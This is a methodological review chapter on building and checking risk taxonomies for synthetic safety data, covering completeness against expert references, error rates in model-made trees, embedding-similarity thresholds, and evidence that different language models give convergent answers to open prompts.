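A completeness score assumes that the reference contains what matters, which Slattery and colleagues give reason to doubt. Each of the 74 documents in their AI Risk Repository covers between 1 and 20 of the repository's 24 subdomains. Only 7% of the documents mention risks from several AI agents interacting, and 3% mention the welfare of AI systems. The score therefore depends heavily on which document serves as the reference, as with the three OWASP lists.

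The Weidinger taxonomy is a direct example of the problem. Slattery and colleagues started their own list from it, partly because other researchers cite it often and its categories are common elsewhere, and then revised the list whenever a risk didn't fit. Judging by the names and descriptions in both lists, at least nine of the 24 final subdomains have no clear counterpart in the original. They include attacks on AI systems, governance failure, and all six subdomains of AI system safety, such as AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. Measured against the later list, the Weidinger taxonomy would have a completeness of about 0.63 at best, lower than the 0.87 that Simula scored against the Weidinger taxonomy.

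The comparison is a little unfair, since the Weidinger taxonomy covers only language models and the later list covers AI in general. But the gap matters to someone building data for agents, because a hierarchy could contain every node in the Weidinger taxonomy and still have none for an agent that acts against its user's wishes.

Experts also cut a list to suit their purpose. *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), a set of questions for testing chat models, kept five of the six risk areas from Weidinger and colleagues and added more detailed levels below them. It dropped the sixth, on automation, access and environmental harms, because its builders assumed a text-only model that can't operate other software. That assumption was sensible for their test, but it would be wrong for an agent builder using the shorter list as a reference.

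The choice of what to include also depends on the writers. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), the report that preceded the 2022 taxonomy, adds some risks based on its writers' own experience. They came from varied disciplines, which should reduce blind spots, but another group might have added different risks. Banko and colleagues aimed to collect the "most common types" of online abuse. Simula's completeness of 0.75 against their list therefore means it missed about a quarter of the common types, and the score doesn't measure its coverage of rare ones.

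The expert hierarchies used as references also change. The AI Risk Repository had 23 subdomains according to its *Repository Updates* (2024) and 24 according to its *Repository Update* (2025). If a model had proposed the additional subdomain in 2024, it would have counted towards the model's novelty then and towards its completeness a year later.

### When a new node is a real gain

Since experts leave things out, some of the nodes that a model adds must be real improvements. Ghamlouch and Alam found some support for this from human judges. They separated cases where the model could recover a hidden expert concept from cases where there was nothing to recover and every proposal was new. Three annotators checked whether each proposal belonged under its parent, had the right level of detail and repeated nothing, and their ratings were high overall. But they saw only proposals that the system's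 own checks had accepted, from the run that had recovered the most hidden concepts, so a typical unfiltered list would probably do worse.

A good new node may not add a new risk. Suppose a model finds 24 of 30 expert nodes, including 18 leaves, and divides each of those leaves into two sensible subtypes. These 36 good new nodes bring its novelty to 1.2 and its coverage to 2.0. Yet every case under them already belonged to an expert category, and six expert nodes are still missing. Davidson and colleagues don't see this extra detail as a problem, since a user can reduce the depth. The finer nodes can also help users write varied tasks, but they don't make up for a missing branch.

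To tell whether a new node adds detail to the expert hierarchy or widens it, a builder can ask for an example case under the node and try to place that case in the expert hierarchy. "Calendar entry passed on with its reason" fits easily under an expert category for leaks of sensitive information, so it adds detail. A case in which two firms' purchasing agents settle into fixing prices fits nowhere in the Weidinger taxonomy, so a node for it would widen the hierarchy.

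Human reviewers could then rate the experts' nodes and the new ones in a single shuffled list, without knowing where each came from. An 85% approval rate for the new nodes would look poor if the experts' nodes got 98%, but good if they got 80%. Simula's judge graded the experts' nodes, but Davidson and colleagues don't publish a soundness score for them, so the 97% for the model's nodes can't be compared with a score for the experts' nodes.

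## Error counts in model-made hierarchies outside safety

Builders of risk hierarchies rarely count the errors in their categories, but some researchers who organise scientific papers and commercial concepts do. Their results are relevant because the model's task is much the same in each field, which is to divide a topic into distinct parts at a sensible level of detail. Overlapping sibling categories and uneven detail probably arise in the same way whether the topic is privacy or machine translation.

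Omission counts from these systems apply less well to risk categories. Most of the systems sort supplied papers or web pages, which contain subjects the model might otherwise omit. A model that expands "disclosure of personal data" has only what it learned in training. Safety training can also cause omissions, but scientific topics seldom trigger it. It is probably why HarmfulQA lacks chemistry questions, and it may be why SAGE-RT's biological weapons branch is filled with treaties.

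### Errors in 1,000 trees of scientific topics

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) collected 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models for *TaxoBench*. They copied the category tree printed in each survey and assigned the 3,815 cited papers to its categories. In one test, a model receives the titles and abstracts of all the papers from one survey and must build a tree in which each paper appears in exactly one leaf. The models tested included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. In another test, seven research agents received only the topic and had to find the papers themselves.

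GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then looked for errors in 1,000 model-made trees. The errors fall into four groups:

| Group | Common errors, with the share of trees that had them | Related fault in a risk hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Missing core branches 77.5%, irrelevant additions 70.8%, missing subfields 58.0% | Omission, drift |
| Siblings | Overlapping meanings 75.9%, inconsistent basis for the split 66.0% | Duplication |
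| Parents and children | Mismatched levels of abstraction 53.0%, misplaced nodes 46.1% | Drift |
| Shape | Imbalance 83.4%, over-expanded branches 49.2%, too shallow 44.6% | Branch imbalance |

These rates look alarming partly because they are shares of trees, and one bad node may be enough for a tree to be counted as flawed. The models' trees averaged about 17 leaves, which suggests roughly 25 nodes per tree. If each node had a 2.5% chance of being misplaced, 47% of such trees would contain at least one misplaced node. The 46.1% in the table is therefore compatible with Simula's result that about 97% of nodes were sound.

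A bigger problem is that GPT-4o's prompt included the expert's tree as "the standard answer", and the criteria for shape were based on how closely the model's tree resembled it. Some of the "imbalance" is therefore only a difference from one expert's choices. Human experts rated 190 trees by the same criteria, and their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.89, corrected for chance. But that check compared the overall scores from 1 to 5 in each group, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o identified individual errors correctly.

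Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues also checked the experts' own trees for two of the errors. They used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They found imbalance in 63.9% of the expert trees and overlapping siblings in 80.6%, a higher overlap rate than GPT-4o had found in the models' trees. The two methods differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. The researchers class the overlap rate as unusable and the rates for imbalance and missing branches as weak evidence. Sibling categories in a real field are related, so a loose enough test will find overlap in almost any tree.

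The 77.5% figure for missing branches has no such comparison. A missing branch also means something different when the model has received all the papers, because the subject is still somewhere in the tree and only lacks its own heading. In a risk hierarchy, a missing heading usually means that nobody writes tasks for that subject.

### Depth and width

Statistics that can be computed without a judge are more dependable. The experts' trees averaged 4.86 levels, counting the root. In 70 runs with different models and settings, the models' trees never averaged more than 3.97. Two graduate students did the same task for ten of the surveys without seeing the experts' trees. Their trees averaged 4.65 levels, close to the experts' 4.70 for those surveys. The models' trees were also wider, with about 3.2 children per parent compared with 2.5 in the experts' trees. The number of leaves varied by model,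 from 11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 28 for GPT-5.6, while the experts averaged 14.

The prompt contained an example with three levels, which might have encouraged shallow trees. Replacing it with a five-level example added only 0.2 to 0.8 levels. Asking explicitly for about five levels brought GPT-5's trees up to the experts' average depth, but the number of leaves rose from 19.5 to 35.1, and two-thirds of them held a single paper. GPT-5's grouping of the papers also agreed only half as well with the experts' grouping.

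Fixing the depth of a risk hierarchy will probably cause some padding of this kind. The effect may be milder because a survey has only about 53 papers to divide, while a risk category has no such limit.

The agents that had to find the papers themselves missed most of those that the experts cited. The best of the original seven found 20.9%, though it listed about 35 papers per topic and so could have found at most two-thirds. A newer agent found 25.1%, but only 8% of the 171 papers it listed per topic were on the experts' lists. VERA fills its risk tree from papers that a model retrieves, so it could have similar gaps, although it runs many searches instead of one.

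### When a node without children is a fault

In *LITE*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined a much larger tree, with 28,117 nodes on four levels. A language model had built it from text that the Chinese company Alibaba had gathered from well-known websites. They report that 24.1% of the nodes, such as "elevator pitch", had no children, and they describe these nodes as hollow. They also found broad and extremely narrow topics on the same level, such as "Service" and "Bus 181 stop coordinates".

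The 24.1% can't refer to all the childless nodes. The parents in this tree have 7.44 children on average, which determines the share of leaves:

```
number of parents = 28,116 links / 7.44 children per parent = 3,779
childless nodes   = 28,117 - 3,779 = 24,338, or 87% of all nodes
```

The figure may include only branches that stop before the deepest level, or only nodes that somebody judged to be empty. In any case, a high share of childless nodes isn't a defect in itself. In a tree where each parent has b children, about 1 − 1/b of the nodes are childless, which is two-thirds even with only three children per parent.

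The reason a branch stops matters. In the office hierarchy, "calendar entry passed on with its reason" is a good leaf because one or two tasks can represent it fairly. "Data given to a person with no right to it" would be a bad leaf because it covers former employees, curious relatives, callers who pose as colleagues and much else. A node can also have no children because the generator refused to expand it or a program failed to read the answer.

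A builder can test a leaf by drafting five tasks for it. If the tasks involve quite different situations, the leaf needs splitting, and if nobody can write a sensible task, it should be removed. This test would also catch the mixture of broad and narrow topics, which is a problem because an equal quota per leaf would give "Service" and the bus stop the same number of tasks.

### Scores for the structure of a tree

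*LITE* is mainly a method for scoring trees. GPT-4o receives a small piece of the tree and gives it four scores from 0 to 10, repeating this three times with the order of the siblings shuffled. One score measures how clear each label is. The other three measure structure: whether each child belongs under its parent, whether the children form a coherent group, and whether they are separate from each other.

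To test the scores, the researchers took a hand-picked tree of 201 nodes and damaged it in three ways:

| Tree | Child fits parent | Siblings coherent | Siblings separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.94 | 5.68 | 6.35 |
| Nodes in random positions | 1.60 | 1.25 | 5.41 |
| Parents and children swapped | 0.12 | 0.97 | 5.84 |
| Every node directly under the root | 6.18 | 0.00 | 6.07 |

The score for how distinct siblings are hardly changed even when the tree was nonsense, because randomly chosen siblings seldom overlap. The score for parents and children stayed high even when the tree had no intermediate levels. A builder who reports only one of these scores could therefore miss a badly flawed hierarchy.

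The large model-built tree scored 4.01 for parent-child fit, while an older tree that a clustering program made from the same text scored 7.02. But sibling nodes in the model's tree were more separate, scoring 6.42 compared with 4.64. Both trees had four levels, and the model's had 11 times as many nodes, so a model may drift when it adds breadth as well as when it adds depth.

Three graduate students also rated the trees. On the large model-built tree, GPT-4o's scores correlated with theirs at 0.92 for parent-child fit and 0.83 for both coherence and separation. Without scoring criteria and examples in the prompt, the correlations fell to 0.83 for fit, 0.41 for coherence and 0.28 for separation. A model's judgment of whether siblings overlap is therefore much less reliable if the prompt doesn't show what a 0, a 5 and a 10 look like.

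The judge's ratings also matched human ratings less closely for larger pieces of the tree, with a correlation of 0.91 for the smallest pieces and 0.21 for the largest. This is a problem for checking a risk hierarchy, because a judge has to be given several branches at once to find duplicates between them.

### Checking parents and siblings together

Some systems try to repair the tree while they build it. Cai, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *SC-Taxo*, describe a typical case of drift. A model was filling the node "supervised learning" when it read in an abstract that a certain algorithm "is a mathematical concept", and it created a child called "Mathematical Concepts". To prevent this, their system works in five steps:

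1. A program groups the papers into a tree of unlabelled clusters by comparing their embeddings. Separately, a language model extracts concepts from the abstracts and arranges them in a tree of its own.
2. The system drops concepts whose papers are scattered over many clusters and names each cluster after a concept that is common in it.
3. For each child, the model writes a title with the root's title, the parent's title and the child's papers in view. The title must therefore fit both what is above it and what is below it.
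4. The model receives the existing siblings and adds missing ones that don't overlap with them and have a similar level of detail.
5. The model scores every concept and removes weak ones. An embedding comparison and a further model check find redundant pairs, and the system keeps the more complete term.

Cai and colleagues tested the system on an older benchmark, also called TaxoBench. They scored each generated tree by the number of edits needed to turn it into the expert tree, with 100 for identical trees. The full system scored 28.7 and the best competitor 23.8. The score fell to 25.1 without the two-way validation, to 24.7 without the sibling step, and to 24.5 without the final filtering. Clustering alone scored 23.7.

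Removing any one of these parts lost most of the gain over clustering alone. The parts may depend on each other, since adding siblings helps little if the redundant ones stay. Chance may also play a role, which is hard to judge because the researchers give no margins of error. A score of 28.7 out of 100 is still far from matching the experts' trees.

A builder with no documents to sort can't use the first two steps and would have to adapt the third and fifth, which also draw on the papers. The sibling step needs only the existing categories. Davidson and colleagues already put a node's siblings in the prompt, and the drop from 28.7 to 24.7 is some evidence that this helps.

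### Three models, a threshold and human review

*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the expansion of a risk category. The researchers wanted to test whether models can detect false claims in reviews of scientific papers. They started from nine broad kinds of error, such as wrong numbers and overgeneralisation, and had models split each into subtypes without giving them any documents to sort. Each leaf carries an instruction for writing a false sentence of that kind, so it serves the same purpose as a leaf with seed tasks. The generator can deliberately leave a node childless by returning an empty list when the node needs no further division.

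Three models (from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families) each built a tree, and Lin and colleagues took Qwen's as the main one. They computed an embedding for the name and description of every node, then compared the embeddings by cosine similarity. This number measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. It is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation:

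```
cosine similarity = (a1 × b1 + a2 × b2) / (length of a × length of b)

(3, 4) and (4, 3):  (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96
(3, 4) and (5, 0):  (15 + 0)  / (5 × 5) = 0.60
```

The procedure kept a node in Qwen's tree only if its similarity to at least one node in another model's tree was above 0.8. This removes Qwen's oddities, but also its good original ideas. Nodes that only Llama or Mistral proposed never enter the tree. The procedure therefore removes nodes without pooling the models' ideas, which can make omissions worse. Agreement is also weak evidence of quality if the models share the same biases.

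The next stage was a search for overlaps across the whole tree. There were about 86,800 pairs of nodes to compare, not counting parents with their own children, which implies that roughly 418 nodes remained. Several models judged whether each pair overlapped, and their consensus reduced the list to 434 pairs.

People then reviewed these pairs using rules for what to merge and what to keep. They merged near-synonyms such as "Citation Year Substitution" and "Publication Year Inaccuracy", and removed nodes that went beyond their parent's meaning. The rules did not allow a top-level category to be duplicated inside another branch. The overlap search and the review together removed over a third of the nodes, leaving 265, even though the prompt had already asked for mutually exclusive categories.

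*HalluPeer* also includes a check against real cases, which is rare for risk hierarchies. Two experts read 1,161 genuine reviews and found 20 false claims. A Qwen model trained on sentences made from the tree flagged all 20 reviews containing these claims, along with 22% of the others. But the same model had already flagged 19 of the 20 before training, so the result is weak evidence that the tree covers the errors reviewers make.

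### What a similarity threshold gets wrong

The office hierarchy shows why people still had to review the pairs. The similarities in this table are invented, but the pattern is common because embeddings reflect shared words as well as shared meaning.

| Pair of nodes | Same risk? | Similarity | Result at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Staff details given in reply to a phishing e-mail" and "Impostor messages that ask for employee information" | Yes | 0.74 | Missed duplicate |
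| "Staff data sent to a former employee" and "A former employee's data sent to staff" | No | 0.91 | Wrongly merged |

The nodes in the second pair use almost the same words, but one is about a recipient who has left the firm and the other is about records that current staff may have no reason to see. No threshold handles both pairs correctly. A threshold of 0.7 would catch the duplicate but also merge the distinct risks, while 0.95 would keep the distinct risks apart but miss the duplicate. A threshold from one project may not suit another, since embedding models differ in the range of scores they produce.

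The effect of a mistake depends on how the threshold is used. If a builder uses it to find duplicates, a score of 0.74 for the phishing pair leaves an extra node in the tree. In *HalluPeer*'s first stage, the same score could remove a good node that both models proposed, if Qwen used one wording and Llama the other.

It is safer to use embeddings only to select pairs for closer review, with a low threshold, and to leave the decision to a model and then a person. Lin and colleagues could have models judge every pair because their tree was small. HARM's 2,255 descriptors would make about 2.5 million pairs, so a tree of that size needs a first filter that takes little compute.

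Nobody reviewed the roughly 86,400 pairs that *HalluPeer*'s models classified as distinct. A random sample would be a poor check, because if 100 real duplicates remained, a sample of 200 pairs would probably contain none. A reviewer would do better to read the most similar of these pairs first, then those from neighbouring categories such as privacy and fraud.

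## What language models list when a question is open

No single list is the correct answer to an expansion prompt. Researchers have tested how models answer open questions in several experiments, though with prompts for metaphors, trees or poems instead of risk subtypes. The models strongly favored certain answers, many of them common to models from different companies, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

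### Similar answers from one model and from many

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot users to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per model to each question. They measured how similar the answers were by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. For the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers to a question was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success.

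Sampling more randomly made little difference. Jiang and colleagues doubled the temperature, which makes less likely words more common. They also used min-p sampling, which excludes any next word less than a tenth as likely as the top candidate. Even so, 61.2% of answer pairs scored above 0.8.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that a similarity score of 0.8 is weaker evidence of similar ideas than it seems. The original paper compared this score only with the similarity of answers to unrelated questions, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. Two answers to the same question share a topic and usually a format, so they score high even if their ideas differ. Among pairs with different ideas, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% scored above 0.8, depending on how they sorted the ideas. The original pairs scored above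 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real convergence remains. They also point out that min-p sampling did not increase diversity in its inventors' own human tests, so its failure here is weak evidence about other remedies.

Embeddings are a fairly crude measure of content. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), Qiu, Hu and colleagues had people rate 90 pairs of answers. The similarity of whole-answer embeddings correlated at 0.42 with people's ratings of similarity in meaning, while a sentence-by-sentence comparison reached 0.61. Across 18 models, they found that answers were close in meaning but quite distinct in wording. Two models can therefore propose the same subtype for a risk hierarchy in words that a simple text match won't connect.

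### Naming one member of a category

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1, for one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", repeating each prompt eight times. Of these experiments, this is the closest to asking for a subtype. It uses exact matching instead of embeddings, so the answers are easy to count.

Oak made up 95% of all the trees. The top answer made up at least 80% of answers in 28 of the 96 categories, and 58% in the median category. Models that avoided the top answer mostly agreed on the next one. Mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, and broccoli made up 83% of the vegetables other than carrot.

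For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models with published norms, which record what people listed for the same category. The top answer averaged 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers. In 14 of these categories, he also gave each model a single vote so that repeated runs didn't count extra. The effective number of answers was then 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The models almost never gave some answers that people often give first. For example, orange was 14% of people's first answers for a fruit but only 3 of 828 model answers.

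The comparison has limits. The people were American undergraduates in about 2004 who wrote long lists, and Parikh used only the first entry from each. The 20 categories also tend to have an obvious top answer. People, too, strongly favor some answers. When asked for a country, 66% of them named the United States, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others.

Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model gives a particular answer. Diamond made up 30% of the answers to "Name a gemstone" but 88% when the prompt used "a precious stone" instead.

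### Rare answers in very large samples

A model that nearly always names an oak when asked for a tree can still name others. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The most common 1% of each model's rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of its rhymes. Yet every model produced at least 9,817 different pairs.

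Some habits were also specific to one family of models. The word "plea" appeared in 26% to 53% of the poems by Google's Gemma models, depending on size, and in at most 2% of the poems by any other model.

Models do give rare answers, but a builder will see few of them. Each model wrote about 70,000 poems. A subtype that comes up once in 1,000 answers would appear about 70 times in a sample that large, but a builder who collects 50 proposals has only a 5% chance of seeing it.

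Asking a model for several answers at once may produce uncommon ones sooner. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. But 132 answers listed several metaphors, although the prompt asked for one. Of the 37 different metaphors in the whole set, 26 appeared only in these lists. Most of the lists came from five models, so the other models may be less able to produce such variety, or just less likely to offer it unasked.

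### Pretraining and later training

Developers train chat models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text from a very large collection. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from example requests and answers. In later stages, developers reward answers that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct.

The largest visible narrowing happens during fine-tuning. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), Fortier, Chen and West asked four models Jiang and colleagues' 100 questions after each later stage of training. After fine-tuning, answers to most questions already had an average similarity above 0.7, and the remaining stages raised it only a little. Parikh found the same pattern in the open model OLMo 3.1 32B. It gave the answer most common among the 105 models 23% of the time after pretraining, 54% after fine-tuning and 57% at the end of training.

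Models seem to acquire these preferences before fine-tuning. Pretrained models often fail to answer the question, so Parikh also examined the probabilities they assigned to about six candidate answers per category. They ranked the usual top answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, fine-tuning didn't raise that share.

Fortier and colleagues tested this directly by fine-tuning a small pretrained Llama model on about 1,000 examples. Thirty showed how to write a metaphor, but none used the five test topics or the images the researchers expected for them. The model still developed a clear favourite image for four of the five topics. In a second experiment, they added one metaphor for each topic. When the metaphor used the model's existing favourite, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92%. The model didn't learn implausible images, such as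 time as a sandwich, from a single example. It needed five to seven copies to learn the time metaphor.

Training after pretraining still affects how strong the habits are. Parikh compared two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained model. One gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, and the other did so in only 7. Qiu and colleagues found that the outputs of two open models kept getting closer in meaning during preference training, which came after fine-tuning.

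These results suggest that fine-tuning a generator on a few expert hierarchies would mostly reinforce subtypes it already tends to list. It might need several examples of an unusual subtype to learn to list it. But this is a guess based on results for metaphors and a model with 8 billion parameters, and a larger, more varied set of expert examples could work better.

### Asking for unusual ideas

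A builder could ask for less obvious subtypes. In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested 25 ways of asking for ideas on 81 design problems, such as an irrigation system or a campaign message. They also varied each problem with adjectives that were typical, untypical or surprising for it. Five models answered with lists averaging 9 to 20 ideas.

Two of their measures separate a rare idea from a wide set of ideas:

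```
novelty   = distance from an idea to the nearest idea
            that plain prompts had produced
diversity = distance from an idea to the nearest other idea
            in the same list
(both averaged over the list)
```

Short instructions to think outside the usual categories, or to include "wild" ideas, raised novelty more than most of the elaborate creativity methods did. Surprising adjectives also raised novelty, but they made the ideas more similar to each other. Ideas from different models also stayed similar and leaned strongly towards digital technology.

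Parikh's results for fruit show how this can happen. Asked for "an unusual fruit", 44 models named durian 44% of the time and rambutan 34%. The request replaced one set of common answers with another, but it also widened the range somewhat, from 4 different fruits with the plain prompt to 12.

Schaeffer and colleagues got a similarly mixed result when they asked models for metaphors that avoid clichés or that other models wouldn't choose. Among answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and the share of answers they couldn't classify roughly doubled.

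Asking only for unusual subtypes may leave out common risks, so a request for originality is most useful alongside a separate request for ordinary subtypes. The builder then gets the answers the model gives most often to each request. The unusual list also needs a stricter check for ideas that don't belong in the category, because none of these measures tests for that.

### From trees and metaphors to risk subtypes

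None of these experiments asked for subtypes of a risk. Applying them to an expansion takes several steps, each of which adds an assumption:

| What researchers measured | What a builder would have to assume |
|---|---|
| One answer dominates many categories, in most models | Most models' lists begin with the same few familiar subtypes |
| Models that avoid the top answer agree on the runner-up | When the prompt lists the familiar subtypes as siblings, models agree on the next ones too |
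| Rare rhymes and images exist but seldom appear | Models know valid subtypes that they seldom list |
| Models almost never give some answers that people often give | Some subtypes that are obvious to people are missing from every model's list |

The first assumption is fairly safe, but it matters least, because a model that always starts with oak can still include willow, birch and cedar in a list of ten. Whether a list leaves something out depends on what comes tenth or twentieth, and the census collected only one-word answers. The agreement on runners-up is some evidence about what comes second in a list, but little evidence about what comes later.

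Risk categories are also more abstract than trees, and in the census, answers for abstract categories were sometimes much less concentrated. Honesty, the top answer for a virtue, made up only 23% of answers. "A way to disclose personal data" may be more like a virtue than a tree, in which case models would agree less and their lists would vary more. The small overlap between AART's two lists of crimes is weak evidence for this, since some entries may match under other names, but it does concern harms.

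Other features of an expansion could make the narrowing worse. Safety training can push models away from some subtypes of a risk, just as it softens harmful tasks, whereas models have no reason to refuse a harmless request such as naming a tree. Models that reason before answering may also give more conventional answers. Of the 25 models in which Parikh could turn reasoning off, 22 gave more typical answers with it on. It is unknown whether this holds for long lists, where reasoning might instead help a model search a category systematically.

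The fourth assumption is the most worrying for a builder and the least certain. Models did not give orange as their first answer, but they would surely include it in a list of twenty fruits. A risk subtype would go missing only if it were rare in the model's whole list, and no experiment here measured that.

Researchers could test this directly by asking ten models for 20 subtypes of "disclosure of personal data", repeating the request 20 times with each model, and having people group the answers by meaning. The researchers could then count how many different subtypes appear at each position in the list. They could also ask a group of office workers and privacy officers the same question to find subtypes that people list and models don't.

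### Whether several generators help

Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of models may add little variety if their training was similar, so a second or third model may not fill as many of the first one's gaps as builders often hope. The gain depends on how differently the models rank the possible answers. Suppose a category has 20 valid subtypes and each of two models lists its top eight. The pooled list will have eight subtypes if both models rank them in the same order, and about 13 if their rankings are unrelated.

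Real models fall somewhere between. Their agreement on oak and mustard suggests similar rankings near the top, but they differ more further down, as with the Gemma models' "plea". Matthews and Hamilton also found that two poems of the same form and subject shared more words when one model wrote both than when randomly chosen models wrote them. Qiu and colleagues compared small open models from 2024 to 2026 and found that each model's answers had become more alike on most measures. Answers from different models had become less alike on most measures, including the sentence-by-sentence comparison, although their whole-answer embeddings had moved closer together. If subtype lists follow this pattern, asking a second model is becoming more useful relative to asking the same one again.

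In the census, models from the same family shared rare answers more often than chance would explain, so two models from different families should give a wider range of answers than two from the same family. Of the 105 models, 27 gave only answers that at least one other model also gave.

How a builder uses the lists may matter more than how many models wrote them. *HalluPeer*, for instance, kept a node only if another model had proposed something similar. The next table uses invented probabilities for three models working independently. Each model has a 0.9 probability of listing a familiar subtype, 0.2 of listing a rare but valid one, and 0.1 of listing a particular mistaken one.

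| Rule | Familiar subtype kept | Rare valid subtype kept | Mistaken subtype kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one model's list | 90% | 20% | 10% |
| Keep that model's entry only if another model agrees | 89% | 7% | 2% |
| Pool all three lists | 99.9% | 49% | 27% |

Keeping only the subtypes that the models agree on removes most of the mistakes, but also about two-thirds of the rare valid subtypes that the first model found. Pooling their lists more than doubles the chance of including a rare subtype, but leaves many more mistakes to remove.

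Both methods work less well when the models share habits. If the three models always produced the same list, neither pooling their lists nor requiring agreement would change it, so all three rows would be identical. Agreement between similar models therefore mainly shows that a node is familiar to them.

In the census, Phi-4 differed most from the other models, and 32% of its answers came from no other model. Parikh examined 22 of these and judged 15 to be valid members of the category, such as pectolite for a mineral. Most of the other seven were not members, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. An agreement rule would have discarded all 22, so such a rule can remove more valid answers than invalid ones. However, the sample is tiny and comes from one unusual model, and risk subtypes are harder to judge than minerals.

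It is better to pool the proposals from several models and judge each one against the definition of its parent. The number of models that proposed a node can help order the work. A node that every model proposed probably needs only a quick check for duplicates, while a node that only one model proposed needs a careful reading, because it could be either drift or a subtype that the others missed.

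To find subtypes that every model misses, people who know the work should write their own lists before reading the models' lists, which might steer them towards the same familiar answers.

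## Experiments that vary the hierarchy and measure the effect

Counting the faults in a hierarchy doesn't show how much they affect the final data. To find out, researchers have to change or remove the hierarchy, keep everything else the same, and compare the resulting data or the models they train or test on it. A few researchers have done parts of this, mostly in subjects like mathematics, programming and law.

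### Attribute lists instead of a tree

An early comparison used flat lists. In *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write training texts for four datasets with 23 to 50 topics each. For news articles, the plain prompt named only the topic, such as "federal budget". A more detailed prompt added a subtopic, location, writing style and length, drawn at random from lists. ChatGPT had proposed the list entries, and people had picked the best ones.

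With plain prompts, about 68% of the news articles were about North America and 0.7% about Africa. Drawing evenly from a list of six continents would give each about 17%. Yu and colleagues trained small classifiers on equal numbers of texts from each kind of prompt. The detailed prompts produced better classifiers and matched the plain prompts' results at 5% of the ChatGPT cost. When the researchers fixed the attributes instead of drawing them at random, the results were substantially worse, so the variety seems to matter more than the extra detail.

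Forcing an even spread can also move texts away from the topic. The real articles the paper shows for "federal budget" are about Detroit's debts and the US Postal Service, while one text generated from a detailed prompt describes civic education in Germany.

To find duplicates between topics, the method has ChatGPT name the five topics most similar to the current one and check whether each proposed subtopic also fits any of them. For example, "effect of trade tariffs on manufacturing companies" fits both "economy" and "international business", so the program drops it from "economy". In a risk hierarchy, this rule could turn a duplicate into an omission. If the program drops phishing from privacy because it also fits fraud, and from fraud because it also fits privacy, no branch includes it. Assigning the shared subtype to one of the two would prevent this.

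### How TreeSynth divides a category

TreeSynth, the method of Wang and colleagues, builds a full tree, but it doesn't ask for subcategories directly. It starts each split from example items:

1. A model writes ten varied sample items for the node.
2. A second call finds the one dimension that best separates the samples, and places each sample under exactly one value of that dimension.
3. A third call adds further values until the list should cover the whole dimension.
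4. Each value becomes a child node, and the procedure repeats down to a fixed depth, which was four in most of the tests.
5. The model writes ten items for each leaf, with every value on the path to that leaf in the prompt.

The instructions for the second step forbid vague values such as "others" and combined values such as "A and B".

For "disclosure of personal data", the samples might all be tasks in which the agent e-mails private details to somebody. The model might then choose "who receives the data" as the dimension, with the values colleague, client and stranger. The third step could add "anyone who can open a shared folder", which the office hierarchy lacked. Completing a named dimension is a narrower task than listing more subtypes, so a model may do it more thoroughly. But the model derives the dimension from the samples, which depend on the generator prior. If all ten samples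 involve e-mail, the model is unlikely to choose "which tool the agent uses" as the dimension.

A level can also divide tasks by something other than topic. In the tree for competition mathematics, one path goes from algebra to equation solving, then to low complexity, then to simple polynomials. A risk hierarchy made this way could have a level for difficulty or writing style, which would make the tasks more varied but add no new risks.

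Some dimensions have too many values to list, such as the numbers in an arithmetic problem. If the list exceeds a limit, TreeSynth makes a single node for the whole dimension and draws a value at random whenever it needs one. The limit was 10 in the first version of the paper and 50 in the published one. This rule avoids thousands of trivial nodes, but it could leave the branches unbalanced. With a limit of 50, a last-level dimension with 50 values gets 50 leaves and 500 items, while one with 51 values gets a single leaf and, if the usual quota of 10 items per leaf applies, 10 items.

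### What the tree adds to training data

Wang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on TreeSynth's data and on several alternatives. These included human-written training data; temperature sampling, which used essentially the same prompt without the line describing the leaf; and Evol-Instruct, in which a model rewrites human-written examples into new ones. The published version of the paper added Persona Hub, which puts a randomly chosen persona in the prompt. The tests covered school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), short Python programs (HumanEval and MBPP), and stories in which a character lacks some information (SimpleToM).

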